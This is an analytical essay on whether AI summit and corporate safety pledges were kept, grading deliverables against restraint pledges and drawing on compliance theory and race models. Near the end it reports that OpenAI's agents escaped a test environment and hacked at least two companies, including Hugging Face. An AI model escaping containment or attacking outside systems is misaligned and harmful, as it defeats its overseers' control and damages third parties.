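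Efforts to extend the idea to other countries have gone badly. In 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons, but every nuclear-armed state, including the US and China, voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The commentary attributes this to the states' reluctance to accept any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. Only a year earlier, the US and Chinese leaders had affirmed human control to each other. Their governments' failure to support the resolution suggests that neither wanted a wider group of countries to hold it to any commitment, though it doesn't withdraw the Lima statement.

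Other promises about military AI come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. These are separate from the summits that began at Bletchley. Each of the three so far has ended with a non-binding document, and support fell sharply at the latest one, in Spain.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
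| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 on a later list | No | No |

Eighty-five countries attended the summit in A Coruña, and 35 of them signed its 20 principles there, The Sun reported. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45 names. It includes three nuclear-armed states, France, the UK and Pakistan, but not the US, China, Russia, India or Israel.

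Some delegates blamed tensions between the US and its European allies more than the text, saying these had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements at all, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). China's delegate promised to strengthen communication and deepen cooperation with other countries, but China did not sign, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

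The document may also have been easier to sign than a stronger one would have been. An expert commission attached to the summits had recommended a permanent dialogue, a central network of experts and a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS found none of the three in the final text. The 2024 document had mentioned human control over nuclear weapons, so on this point states promised less in 2026 than two years earlier, and fewer of them signed. The summit ended without any indication of whether there would be another.

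The table of grades leaves out the military declarations because they are mostly principles for national policy with no dates attached, and there is no good public record of whether states have followed them. The shrinking number of signatories measures how willing states are to make promises, not whether they keep them.

| Pledge | Deadline | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals for shared risk thresholds, from 27 countries and the EU | Paris summit, February 2025 | No published proposal; still no shared limits in November 2026 | Lapsed |
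| Pre-deployment access for government testers | None | Little access for the UK in early 2024; regular testing later by the UK and US institutes; UK access interrupted in September 2026 and reportedly restored in October | Partly kept |
| Companies not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds | None; applied from May 2024 | Some models held back; eight of twenty companies published no proper framework; four leading developers weakened or removed commitments to pause | Partly kept |
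| US–Chinese statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons | None | No reported breach, and no outside check | Kept |

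## Whether the contrast is real or an effect of counting

Signatories kept five of the seven deliverable pledges that have come due and partly kept the other two. Of the four constraint pledges, they kept one, partly kept two and let one lapse. With only eleven pledges, this difference could be due to chance. Randomly assigning the eleven grades to the pledges would give the deliverable pledges at least five of the six "kept" grades about one time in five.

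A sceptic can therefore accept every grade and still doubt that signatories treat the two kinds of promise differently.

### The sceptic's case

Someone who counts kept promises from public sources will find nearly all the kept deliverables but miss many of the kept restraints. Anyone can download a published safety framework, but outsiders usually can't see that a company has decided not to train a dangerous model, and the company may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. This observation bias can distort the comparison even between two promises by the same company. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), it often remained unclear whether companies were following the frameworks they had published.

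Constraint pledges are also vaguer. It is easy to check whether a company published a framework by the French summit, but much harder to grade the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model. Zhang and colleagues call that promise "a strong pre-commitment", but each company judges its own compliance. A careful grader who can't tell whether a company kept a pledge will tend to write "partly kept". Many vague pledges could therefore get that grade even if the companies had kept all of them.

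The accords are also few, and their signatories overlap. Ten of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul had already signed the White House commitments in 2023. The deliverables depend on each other as well, since ministers tied the scientific report to a summit that was already planned. The eleven grades therefore provide fewer than eleven independent pieces of evidence, and the one-in-five estimate probably overstates the evidence for the contrast.

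Finally, whoever sorts the pledges already knows how they turned out, which can bias even an honest sorting. If ministers had brought proposals on risk thresholds to the Paris summit, it would have been natural to count the proposals among the documents governments delivered on time. They brought none, so it is natural to remember the thresholds as a limit they failed to agree on.

This argument is good and partly right. One way to test it is to compare promises within a single document, because they have the same signatories and graders.

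### Thirty indicators from one document

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Eight companies had joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The document contains eight commitments:

- red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults
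- sharing information about risks
- securing model weights
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- watermarking AI-made images and audio
- reporting publicly on models
- researching risks to society
- using AI on society's greatest challenges

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, giving 480 scores. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

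Two of the researchers scored all 480 separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, though two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The whole team then discussed and settled the other 117. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. The team also sharpened its criteria during scoring, so the rubric wasn't completely fixed before anyone had seen the evidence.

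The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%.

The most telling contrast is within the commitment on sharing information. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing it, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up. But the researchers found that only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the American institute. Joining a forum is a deliverable, while handing over non-public information limits what a company may withhold. The other two indicators fell in between, with nine companies sharing information with other companies and seven belonging to a forum whose members exchanged sensitive information about risks.

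This comparison addresses the objection that different accords had different signatories. It doesn't remove observation bias, because Consortium membership is public, while a company that quietly warned an official about a dangerous model would score zero. The gap also depends heavily on one judgement by the researchers. NIST is part of the government, so they could have counted Consortium membership as sharing with government, and then all 16 companies would have scored. They chose not to because they found no evidence that companies passed non-public information through the Consortium, and that seems right.

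Sorting bias also affects this comparison, because anyone who picks this pair from the thirty indicators already knows that one scored 100% and the other 12.5%.

### Promises that would leave a trace

Some promises leave a public trace if a company keeps them. For these, a zero is much better evidence that the company did nothing.

Public reporting is the clearest example because it is the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to publish information about what they had done. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. A company can publish both in the same document, so a difference in visibility can't explain the gap.

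Strict marking explains some of the contrast. Nvidia published safety results but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, so it got no point. A looser rule would lift the total above five, but probably not close to 16, because the researchers found no relevant evidence for companies such as Adobe, Salesforce and Stability AI.

Bug bounties reward outsiders for reporting flaws. A bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports, so a company with no public bounty almost certainly doesn't have one. The average score on this commitment was 34%, and eight companies got zero.

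The 34% average is a little unfair. The companies had promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems or to include those systems in their existing bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company could do exactly what it had promised and score only half. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies, or 50%, kept the promise. The other eight still had nothing to show more than a year after most of the companies signed.

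These two results count against the sceptic's view, because companies fell short on promises that anyone could have seen them keep. They also count against the contrast, because published safety evaluations and a bounty programme are both deliverables, and companies did badly on them.

### Zeros and full marks that mean little

Model-weight security is the commitment closest to a pure constraint, because it limits who inside a company may access the weights. It also had the lowest average, which the paper gives as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the body.

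The difference seems to come from a single company, Palantir. In the detailed scores, the researchers give it all three points by default because, as far as they know, it doesn't develop frontier models, but in the opening summary they list it among the companies that scored zero. The total is 11 out of 48 (22.9%) with Palantir's points and 8 out of 48 (17%) without them. Leaving Palantir out altogether gives 18%, which is probably the fairest figure. The choice changes the average for all eight commitments by less than one percentage point.

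We can learn little from these figures about how secure the weights were. The companies never promised to publish their security arrangements, and the researchers accept that disclosing them fully could make the weights less safe. Only Anthropic earned the point for a programme to detect insider threats. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large cloud businesses and very likely have such programmes too, but they hadn't described one that clearly covered their AI models. The sceptic is right about this commitment. A zero isn't evidence of a broken promise, because a company that keeps its promise in secret also scores zero.

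Strict scoring rules also produced zeros elsewhere. Salesforce disclosed 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because it didn't show that they covered the risks listed in the commitment. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers decided it covered only what AI can do, not its nature, limits and impact.

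Some high scores mean just as little. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies got full marks by default because they don't make models that produce images or audio. The other eight averaged about 84%.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the scientific report that began at Bletchley, cites the study as finding that companies showed the highest commitment to measures such as watermarking and the lowest to weight security. The ranking is accurate, and watermarking would still come first without the default points. But the ranking is a poor measure of how committed the companies were, since their silence may account for many of the lowest scores.

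### Full marks for a loose promise

An AI promise by the G20, a group of large economies, suggests that vague promises are easy to grade as kept, although the sceptic also argued that they are hard to grade this way. At their New Delhi summit in September 2023, G20 leaders said they would work together "to promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI".

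The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members keep the promises they make at summits. Its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members full marks on the AI promise, including Russia, which had the lowest overall score. The AI promise ranked first of the nine commitments assessed, which averaged 85%. The promise to work on closing the gender pay gap ranked last, with 70%.

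Full compliance was easy to achieve. A member had to do something to promote cooperation and something to further discussions, but its action didn't have to be new, and Raina and Batra counted a verbal affirmation as promoting cooperation. Two months earlier, their *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) had put the score at 95% because Argentina and Mexico received only partial marks. Even then, they credited Argentina with strong action on cooperation for agreeing to a resolution on AI that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus, which meant a country could meet half of the promise by not objecting to a resolution.

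The choice of which promises to assess also matters. Raina and Batra assessed nine of the summit's 290 commitments. Their selection criteria included whether members could comply at least partly within a year and whether anyone could measure their performance. These criteria are sensible for a yearly report card, but an open-ended promise of restraint would have trouble meeting either.

Vague wording gives the grader more discretion, so it doesn't always lower a grade. The result depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt. Wang and colleagues required companies to show that they had acted and counted a company's silence against it, whereas Raina and Batra accepted almost any relevant action, and everyone passed.

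The grades for the accords lean towards the second approach where restraint can't be observed. The US–Chinese statement on nuclear weapons counts as kept because nobody has reported a breach. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, it would score zero, since neither country has published evidence of how it is complying. The promise not to develop or deploy dangerous models was likewise graded "partly kept" even though outsiders can't see most of the decisions involved. The sceptic points out that hidden restraint makes signatories look worse than they are, but doesn't mention that hidden breaches make them look better.

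If we exclude those two pledges and count only promises whose performance outsiders could observe, two constraint pledges remain. Governments let the plan for shared thresholds lapse, and companies only partly kept the promise of access, which testers can judge by whether they received a model. Neither pledge was fully kept, whereas five of the seven deliverables were. Observation bias therefore can't be the whole explanation, though two pledges are a very small sample.

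### Moving two borderline pledges

Sorting bias is easier to test, because one can sort the pledges differently and see whether the contrast remains. The Seoul thresholds and the companies' safety frameworks are the hardest to classify.

The thresholds could count as a deliverable, since ministers planned only to produce proposals, and the frameworks could count as a constraint, since they are supposed to limit what companies do later. If companies were promising those limits, publishing a framework only partly keeps the promise. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

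As in the card-dealing exercise, the last column of the table gives the chance that the deliverable pledges would get at least five of the six "kept" grades if the grades were assigned at random.

| Sorting | Deliverable pledges kept | Constraint pledges kept | Chance of this result or a stronger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| As graded | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 20% |
| Thresholds count as a deliverable | 5 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 42% |
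| Frameworks count as a constraint | 5 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 7% |
| Both moved | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 20% |

Signatories kept a larger share of the deliverable pledges than of the constraint pledges in every version of the count. But reclassifying a single pledge can make the gap look like chance or like a fairly strong pattern. Reclassifying both restores the original totals. The thresholds, the only pledge that lapsed, then count as a deliverable, so no constraint pledge has lapsed.

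The tally has a more serious problem, which moving these pledges doesn't fix. Governments or intergovernmental bodies made all six promises that were kept. The four promises that depended mainly on companies and other organisations were all graded "partly kept". So the grades follow who made the promise even more closely than what kind of promise it was.

Part of the contrast comes from the grading. When twenty companies each promise to publish something, the grade is "partly kept" if only some of them do, whereas a single scientific report either comes out or doesn't. The grading therefore gave the governments' deliverables a very good chance of being marked "kept" and the companies' deliverables little chance.

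Among governments alone, the contrast remains but is weak. Governments kept all five deliverable pledges that have come due. Of their two constraint pledges, they let the one on thresholds lapse and, as far as anyone can tell, kept the nuclear statement. The strongest evidence is still the pair of promises from Seoul, because the same ministers set the same deadline for both and met it only for the report.

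For companies, the White House scores matter more than the grades because the grades can't separate the two kinds of promise. The scores support a narrower contrast than one between all deliverables and all constraints. Every company joined a forum and described what its models could do, but far fewer published serious safety evaluations, and only two could show that they gave the government information it couldn't get elsewhere. Observation bias can't easily explain the missing safety evaluations, but it may partly explain the low score for sharing with government and mostly explain the low score for weight security.

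The evidence suggests that governments reliably produced the reports and bodies they had promised, but there is little good public evidence that promises of restraint or access were fully kept. This does not mean that signatories let most of their constraint pledges lapse, since only one clearly lapsed and it is a borderline case. Companies had a mixed record even on deliverables, readily publishing some and holding back others.

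## The first explanation: the kept promises were cheap

States keep most of the treaties they sign, and by the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists had concluded from this that treaties need little enforcement. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states usually comply but disputed that conclusion.

They explained why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which cut its music budget, and fifteen in a district that didn't. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, even though hers now rehearse 75% less, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she didn't check what the orchestras were playing, and an orchestra that rehearses less can pick easier music.

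Governments choose which agreements to negotiate, so a high rate of compliance could mean either that states will keep almost any promise or that they mostly make promises they find easy to keep. Telling these apart requires knowing the depth of commitment, which is how far an agreement moves a state from what it would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues suggest two baselines for what it would have done: the situation on the day of signing, or a continuation of the earlier trend. They admit that both are crude.

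They also built a small model of why depth matters, in which two countries that charge each other 100% tariffs agree to cut them. Each would gain by cheating while the other complies, and as the agreed cut gets bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A deeper treaty therefore needs a harsher threat behind it. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of retaliating forever supports a cut of only about 37%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why a record of keeping small promises is weak evidence that countries will keep large ones.

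The history of arms control fits this explanation quite well. In 1972, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their launchers for intercontinental missiles. The US wasn't building any at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. The next agreement, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in the gases covered by the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came before countries had ratified it. When world trade rules did become more demanding, governments also made it much easier to retaliate against violators.

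The START treaty is harder to explain this way, because it cut nuclear warheads by 40% without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was falling apart, so the old trend is a bad guide to what would have happened without the treaty. They may be right, but a critic could say they have explained away the best counterexample to their argument.

### Ambiguity and lack of capacity

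Downs and colleagues were mainly answering *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), in which two lawyers argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose. In their view, bureaucracies find it easier to follow an existing rule than to weigh the pros and cons again each time. When states do fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or skills to do what they promised, or the changes take years.

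Their example of lacking capacity is a reporting duty. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half the members had fully reported their use of ozone-damaging gases. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the figures without technical help.

Chayes and Chayes also doubted that anyone could measure how often states comply in general. They asked how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treated a tendency to comply as a useful working assumption and didn't claim to have proved it.

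Downs and colleagues reply that some violations are plainly deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons. Two American carriers weighed closer to 36,000, and Japan often hid its own violations. Neither country had misunderstood the limit or lacked the means to build a smaller ship.

The AI record partly supports both sides. Ambiguity is a good explanation for the record on the companies' promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't control, because each company decides for itself what counts as controlled. Lack of capacity may explain why some small firms were missing from the OECD's second round. But neither explains why safety frameworks are missing from IBM and Samsung, which had the money and a clear deadline.

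### What the promises cost

Safety institutes are probably the most expensive thing governments delivered. DSIT, the British department for science and technology, has published its plans for the UK institute up to 2029/30. NIST (2026) gives the official figures for the American centre in a budget presentation. IFP, a think tank, gives a different figure, perhaps because it counts different things, and argues that the centre has too little money for its work.

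The table sets these budgets beside the cost of a delayed release. The last two amounts are rough estimates, with the assumptions stated.

| Item | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, 2025/26 | £66 million | DSIT's planned budget |
| UK institute, each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million | DSIT's planned budget |
| US centre, before the proposed increase | $11 million a year | NIST |
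| US centre, financial year 2027 | $28 million | NIST's budget request, which Congress need not grant |
| US centre, operational budget | $15 million | IFP |
| Scientific report | About £3 million a year | A guess: 30 full-time staff at £100,000 each |
| Four-week delay to a major model | About $150 million | An illustration: a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year loses a tenth of four weeks' revenue |

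The estimate for the delay could be badly wrong in either direction. Customers might keep using the old model and upgrade a month later, and the developer would lose almost nothing. How many would leave depends mostly on what its rivals are selling. But even a small loss could exceed the public budgets. If the developer lost 1% of its revenue over those four weeks, it would lose about $15 million, more than NIST's $11 million for a year of the American centre. At 5%, the delay would cost roughly as much as a year of the UK institute. A company that shelves a finished model could lose far more, because it has already paid for the training.

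Who pays also matters. The British government spends more than £1 trillion a year, so it can easily find £60 million, and the minister who announces the institute gets credit for it. A company's managers would have to explain a $150 million loss to investors, who may not consider a summit promise a good reason.

So far this supports the explanation, but money is a poor measure of how much a promise changes what a government does. The UK was already setting up its institute when it hosted the Bletchley summit, so its promise was expensive but changed little. Proposals for shared risk thresholds would have taken some officials a few months, yet governments let that pledge lapse. Judged by budgets alone, the explanation predicts the wrong outcome for both promises. It can still account for them if we include what would have followed. Once a proposal existed, each government would have had to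 accept or reject a limit on its own companies, and officials who saw this coming had a reason not to write the first draft.

The same commitment can also require more change from one signatory than from another. Anthropic had published a safety framework before it promised to publish one at Seoul, so keeping the promise required almost nothing new. A company that had never written such a policy had to decide which risks it would test for and who inside the company could stop a release.

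### How many parties have to act

A promise can be cheap in a second sense, which is that very few parties have to do anything. Suppose that each party does its share with a probability of 0.9. If one host can fulfil the promise alone, it is kept 90% of the time. If 27 states all have to act, and each acts or fails independently of the others, the chance is 0.9 multiplied by itself 27 times:

0.9^27 ≈ 0.058, or about 6%

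No state in this example is unreliable. But for there to be a 90% chance that all 27 states keep their promises, each would need about a 99.6% chance of keeping its own, which is a lot to expect of a government over several years and perhaps an election.

This may explain the two dated promises from Seoul better than money does. A team of experts could write the scientific report without every minister approving each sentence. But a threshold is only shared if every government accepts it, so any one government could delay it.

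The calculation treats the states as independent, but governments watch each other, face the same deadline and hear from the same host. If they all perform or all fail together, the promise is kept 90% of the time, as if a single state had made it. The real figure for 27 states that each perform 90% of the time is probably between 6% and 90%, but nobody knows where. It could be below 6% if some governments do less because they expect others to do the work. States also differ in importance, since a few countries with large technical staffs could have drafted thresholds for everyone while others only had to agree.

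The calculation explains less about the safety frameworks. If each of the twenty companies had a 90% chance of publishing one, all twenty would do so only about 12% of the time, so it isn't surprising that the pledge was not fully kept. But the expected number of frameworks would be about eighteen, and the chance of twelve or fewer would be less than one in a thousand. Even allowing for companies that influence each other, most of the shortfall must come from companies whose chance of publishing was well below 90%.

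Downs and colleagues suggested instead that deeply cooperative agreements often have few members because a small group can leave out the states most likely to cheat, then set and enforce a higher standard. This could force states to choose between a demanding accord and one that nearly everybody signs, though Downs and colleagues said they did not know whether it does. The AI summits mostly favored broad participation.

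### Why anyone signed the costly promises

If states and companies avoid promises they don't expect to keep, they should have refused to sign the demanding ones. Downs and colleagues say that states will rarely put great effort into negotiating a treaty that its members will keep violating. Yet twenty companies signed the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy models that are too dangerous, and keeping it could require a company to give up its most valuable product.

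One way to defend the explanation is to separate the burden of signing an agreement from the burden of carrying it out. Lawyers call an agreement hard law if it binds the parties, states their duties precisely and lets a third party, such as a court, interpret it and settle disputes. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these points. Governments often have good reasons to prefer soft law, because it is quicker to agree on, restricts them less and is easier to revise when they don't yet understand the problem, which is a serious consideration with AI.

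The AI accords are among the softest written agreements. Guzman (2003) describes three ways states can make their promises more credible: using a formal treaty instead of soft law, agreeing to compulsory dispute settlement, and setting up monitoring. All three give a state more to lose by breaking a promise. Most of the accords use none of them. A signatory that breaks a promise may be embarrassed, but it faces no court or penalty under the accord, and it can take this into account before it signs.

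A promise is also easier to sign when its cost seems far off. In May 2024, companies may have thought it would be a long time before the Seoul promise of restraint stopped a release. If a company saw a 5% chance of ever having to give up $1 billion, the expected cost of signing was $50 million. If it also thought it could rewrite its threshold before it blocked a release, the expected cost was close to zero. These numbers are invented, but the signers could have reasoned roughly this way without doing the arithmetic. They may also have been sincere and thought less about a cost that would fall on their successors.

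Qualifiers also weaken promises. Gruchalla-Wesierski, in *A Framework for Understanding "Soft Law"*, defines soft law by how much discretion it leaves to the party it binds. The definition covers both legal and non-legal instruments, so even a treaty can be soft if its wording is loose enough. The Paris Call's promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" is soft in two ways, because the text isn't binding and the developer can usually argue that a particular evaluation wouldn't have been appropriate. Chayes and Chayes note that negotiators who can't settle an issue often use wording that each side can interpret in its own way. This lets everyone sign, but the disagreement returns when someone has to act.

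Qualifiers and non-binding form should lead to different results, though. A qualifier makes a promise easy to keep as well as easy to sign, so qualified promises should have a good record, like the full marks G20 members got for promoting discussions about AI. Non-binding form only reduces the consequences of breaking a promise, so a clear promise can still be hard to keep. If this explanation is right, vaguely worded pledges will mostly count as kept, and signatories will let clear, demanding ones lapse. If a pledge lapses despite a generous escape clause, the ease of signing doesn't explain why nobody used the clause.

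Summits give signatories further reasons to sign. Velasco and colleagues credit the AI summits' early achievements partly to their regular schedule. A schedule helps hosts get promises, but it also leaves every host needing something to announce on a fixed day. A leader who signs gets the photograph and the headlines that day, while any failure to keep the promise shows up much later, often under another host. Chayes and Chayes thought some states had likewise joined human rights treaties to please an audience at home or abroad, with little intention of complying.

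The New Delhi declaration's wording is what we would expect if hosts make texts easier to sign. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, which summarizes a blog post by Marília Maciel, describes the cautious phrasing as a retreat from even modest collective ambition. India had moved many of its priorities into working groups and voluntary initiatives.

The United States and the UK declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement even though it too was non-binding, which doesn't fit well with the idea that signing such texts is easy. They must have seen some drawback, perhaps the political message it would send or having the text quoted back at them later. If governments sometimes refuse non-binding texts, the ones they do sign mean a little more than this explanation allows.

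### What would count against it

If applied carelessly, this explanation fits any outcome, because one can call every kept promise shallow and say that every broken one was easy to sign. To test it, one would have to use each signatory's earlier plans and budgets to rate the depth of its pledges before knowing how they turned out, then check whether the deeper pledges were kept less often.

Signatories sometimes fail to keep even easy promises, which is evidence against this explanation. The missing safety frameworks and OECD reports are both examples. Chayes and Chayes also call states' record on treaty reporting duties "generally disappointing" and attribute this to low priority or weak bureaucracies.

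Burdensome promises that signatories keep without being forced to would be stronger evidence. Access for government testers is the best candidate so far. It became routine only after the companies signed, so it was a real change by the first of Downs and colleagues' two baselines. But the developers also got free testing by skilled staff and good relations with a government that might buy from them or regulate them. If the tests rarely delayed a release, granting access may have been only a small burden.

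A clearer case would be a developer that held back a profitable model for months and could show that it would have released the model if it hadn't signed. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public doesn't show this, because the company had other reasons to be careful.

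## The second explanation: rivals made restraint expensive

How much a company loses by holding back a model depends largely on what its rivals do. If they hold back too, its customers have nowhere better to go, but if they don't, some customers will leave and the dangerous capability will probably reach the public anyway. According to this explanation, signatories may have meant what they promised, but competition made it too expensive to keep restraints that their rivals didn't share.

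### Two developers and one table

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between holding back a risky model and racing to release it. The payoffs below are made up, and higher is better. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't help unless there is a penalty for breaking the promise, because otherwise the payoffs stay the same.

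Publishing a report doesn't cause this problem, because a rival gains almost nothing from it. If writing a safety framework lowers A's payoff by 0.1 points, it does so whether or not B writes one, and B wins no customers. Slightly friendlier treatment from regulators could make up for that loss.

In this table, racing is worth exactly one point more than holding back, whatever the other developer does. Lawsuits or angry customers would stop the race if they took more than one point from a developer that raced. So the explanation depends on how large such losses are, as well as on whether there are rivals.

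### How many rivals there are and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. Enmity, or e, runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

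When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses the same safety level, up to a maximum of 1:

s = µ / (e × n)

More rivals lead to fewer precautions. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but disaster is also more likely if it does. When there are many teams, each is unlikely to win, so the extra danger matters less in its decision.

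The next table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1 to get the chance of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous here, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Reducing enmity helps a lot. Lowering the level of enmity, e, to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster for five teams that know nothing from 60% to 20%.

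However, adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Making every team's capability public can also be safer than having each team know only its own, when skill matters little and enmity is low.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. The leader therefore takes less care when its lead is small. AI developers are fairly close to this case, since they publish test scores and customers can compare their models. But the race model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new models every few months, so its percentages are not reliable forecasts.

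### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

At Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI promised not to deploy models whose risks it couldn't control. In April 2025, it wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions on the clause. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

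These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but might not stop it. OpenAI would only have to stay somewhat safer than the least careful developer, however careless that developer was. The condition about overall risk would also become easier to meet once a rival had released a dangerous model, because a second model offering the same help to attackers adds less danger than the first. Still, the clause shows only that OpenAI expected this pressure, not that it has ever given in to it.

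Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next risk level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops that pledge, citing a "collective action problem". The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

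In place of the old pledge, Anthropic made promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
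- If a competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, the same situation in which the leader takes the fewest precautions in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But Anthropic's promise to hold back if all the others do shows more restraint than the payoff table predicts, since a developer with those payoffs would race even against careful rivals.

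This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but competition was not the company's only reason. In a post announcing the policy, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often couldn't determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate was against regulation, and that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report in which the highest level of security for model weights is described as "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would also have had trouble with the tests and the security.

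Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful developers pressed on, had "not yet arisen". It had introduced its stricter protections in May 2025 without excessive burden. So it dropped the pledge because of competitive pressure it expected later. Blaming rivals would also be convenient for a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons, but Anthropic could have drawn much less criticism by quietly making its thresholds easier to meet.

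### Requests to slow down together

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and called on the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

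The letter assumes that race pressure is real. It calls for tools to slow everyone down. Employees who thought one company could safely slow down by itself could have asked their own employer to do it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar request in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
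2. Developers in democratic countries agree safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

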